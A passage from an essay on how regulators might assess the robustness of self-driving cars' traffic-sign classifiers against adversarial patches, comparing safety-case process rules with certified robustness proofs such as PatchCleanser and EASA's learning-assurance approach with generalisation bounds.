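An advantage of rules about process is that they don't fix the threat model in law. If a 2020 regulation had required a certificate of robustness against small stickers, it would not have covered fluorescent ink or infrared light. An authority that reviews a safety case can ask about a new attack as soon as somebody publishes it, and the manufacturer can respond with an infrared filter, a better map or a lower speed. These remedies may protect the car better than a more robust classifier. Hamon and Junklewitz make the similar point that measures outside the AI model can reduce weaknesses within it. A process can also cover the whole chain from the sign to the brakes, which the sign certificates don't.

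The weakness of process rules is that they rely on the authority to recognise poor evidence. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria and produces most of the test results. An inspector who spot-checks a safety case might never see the attack code, so errors like those in the tests of Bayesian networks could go unnoticed.

An authority could check PatchCleanser's proofs of robustness without designing any attacks, and no later attack within the threat model could lower the result. Each certificate requires 666 classifications of a clean picture, which the authority could run on its own secret collection of photographed signs. At the 17 milliseconds that Xiang and colleagues measured for one classification, 10,000 pictures would take about 31 hours on one graphics card. Hamon and Junklewitz suggest that, because machine learning is mathematical, formal verification may eventually play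 a direct part in risk assessment.

Aviation regulators, who tend to be stricter, are taking a middle course. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out its approach to machine learning in a concept paper in 2024 and published draft rules in late 2025. The paper describes a process called learning assurance, which covers data, training and verification, and includes stability, robustness and information security. The agency also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform in use than in tests. In the simplest such bound, for $n$ independent test pictures, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. For the 12,630 test pictures of the German sign benchmark and 99.9% confidence, this is 1.7 percentage points. The bound is proven, but it does not guarantee performance under attack,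 because it assumes that the pictures in use come from the same source as the test pictures.

A vehicle regulator could make a robustness proof one of its fixed tests, for example by requiring a minimum certified accuracy against a patch that covers 2% of a sign. Manufacturers might then optimise for exactly that patch and accept more errors on clean signs, so the test would also need to set a minimum accuracy without an attack and a limit on needless braking. The safety-case rules leave the choice of evidence open, so a manufacturer could submit a certificate now, before any such test exists, provided that the rest of the case explains how the car handles signs and attacks that the certificate doesn't cover.
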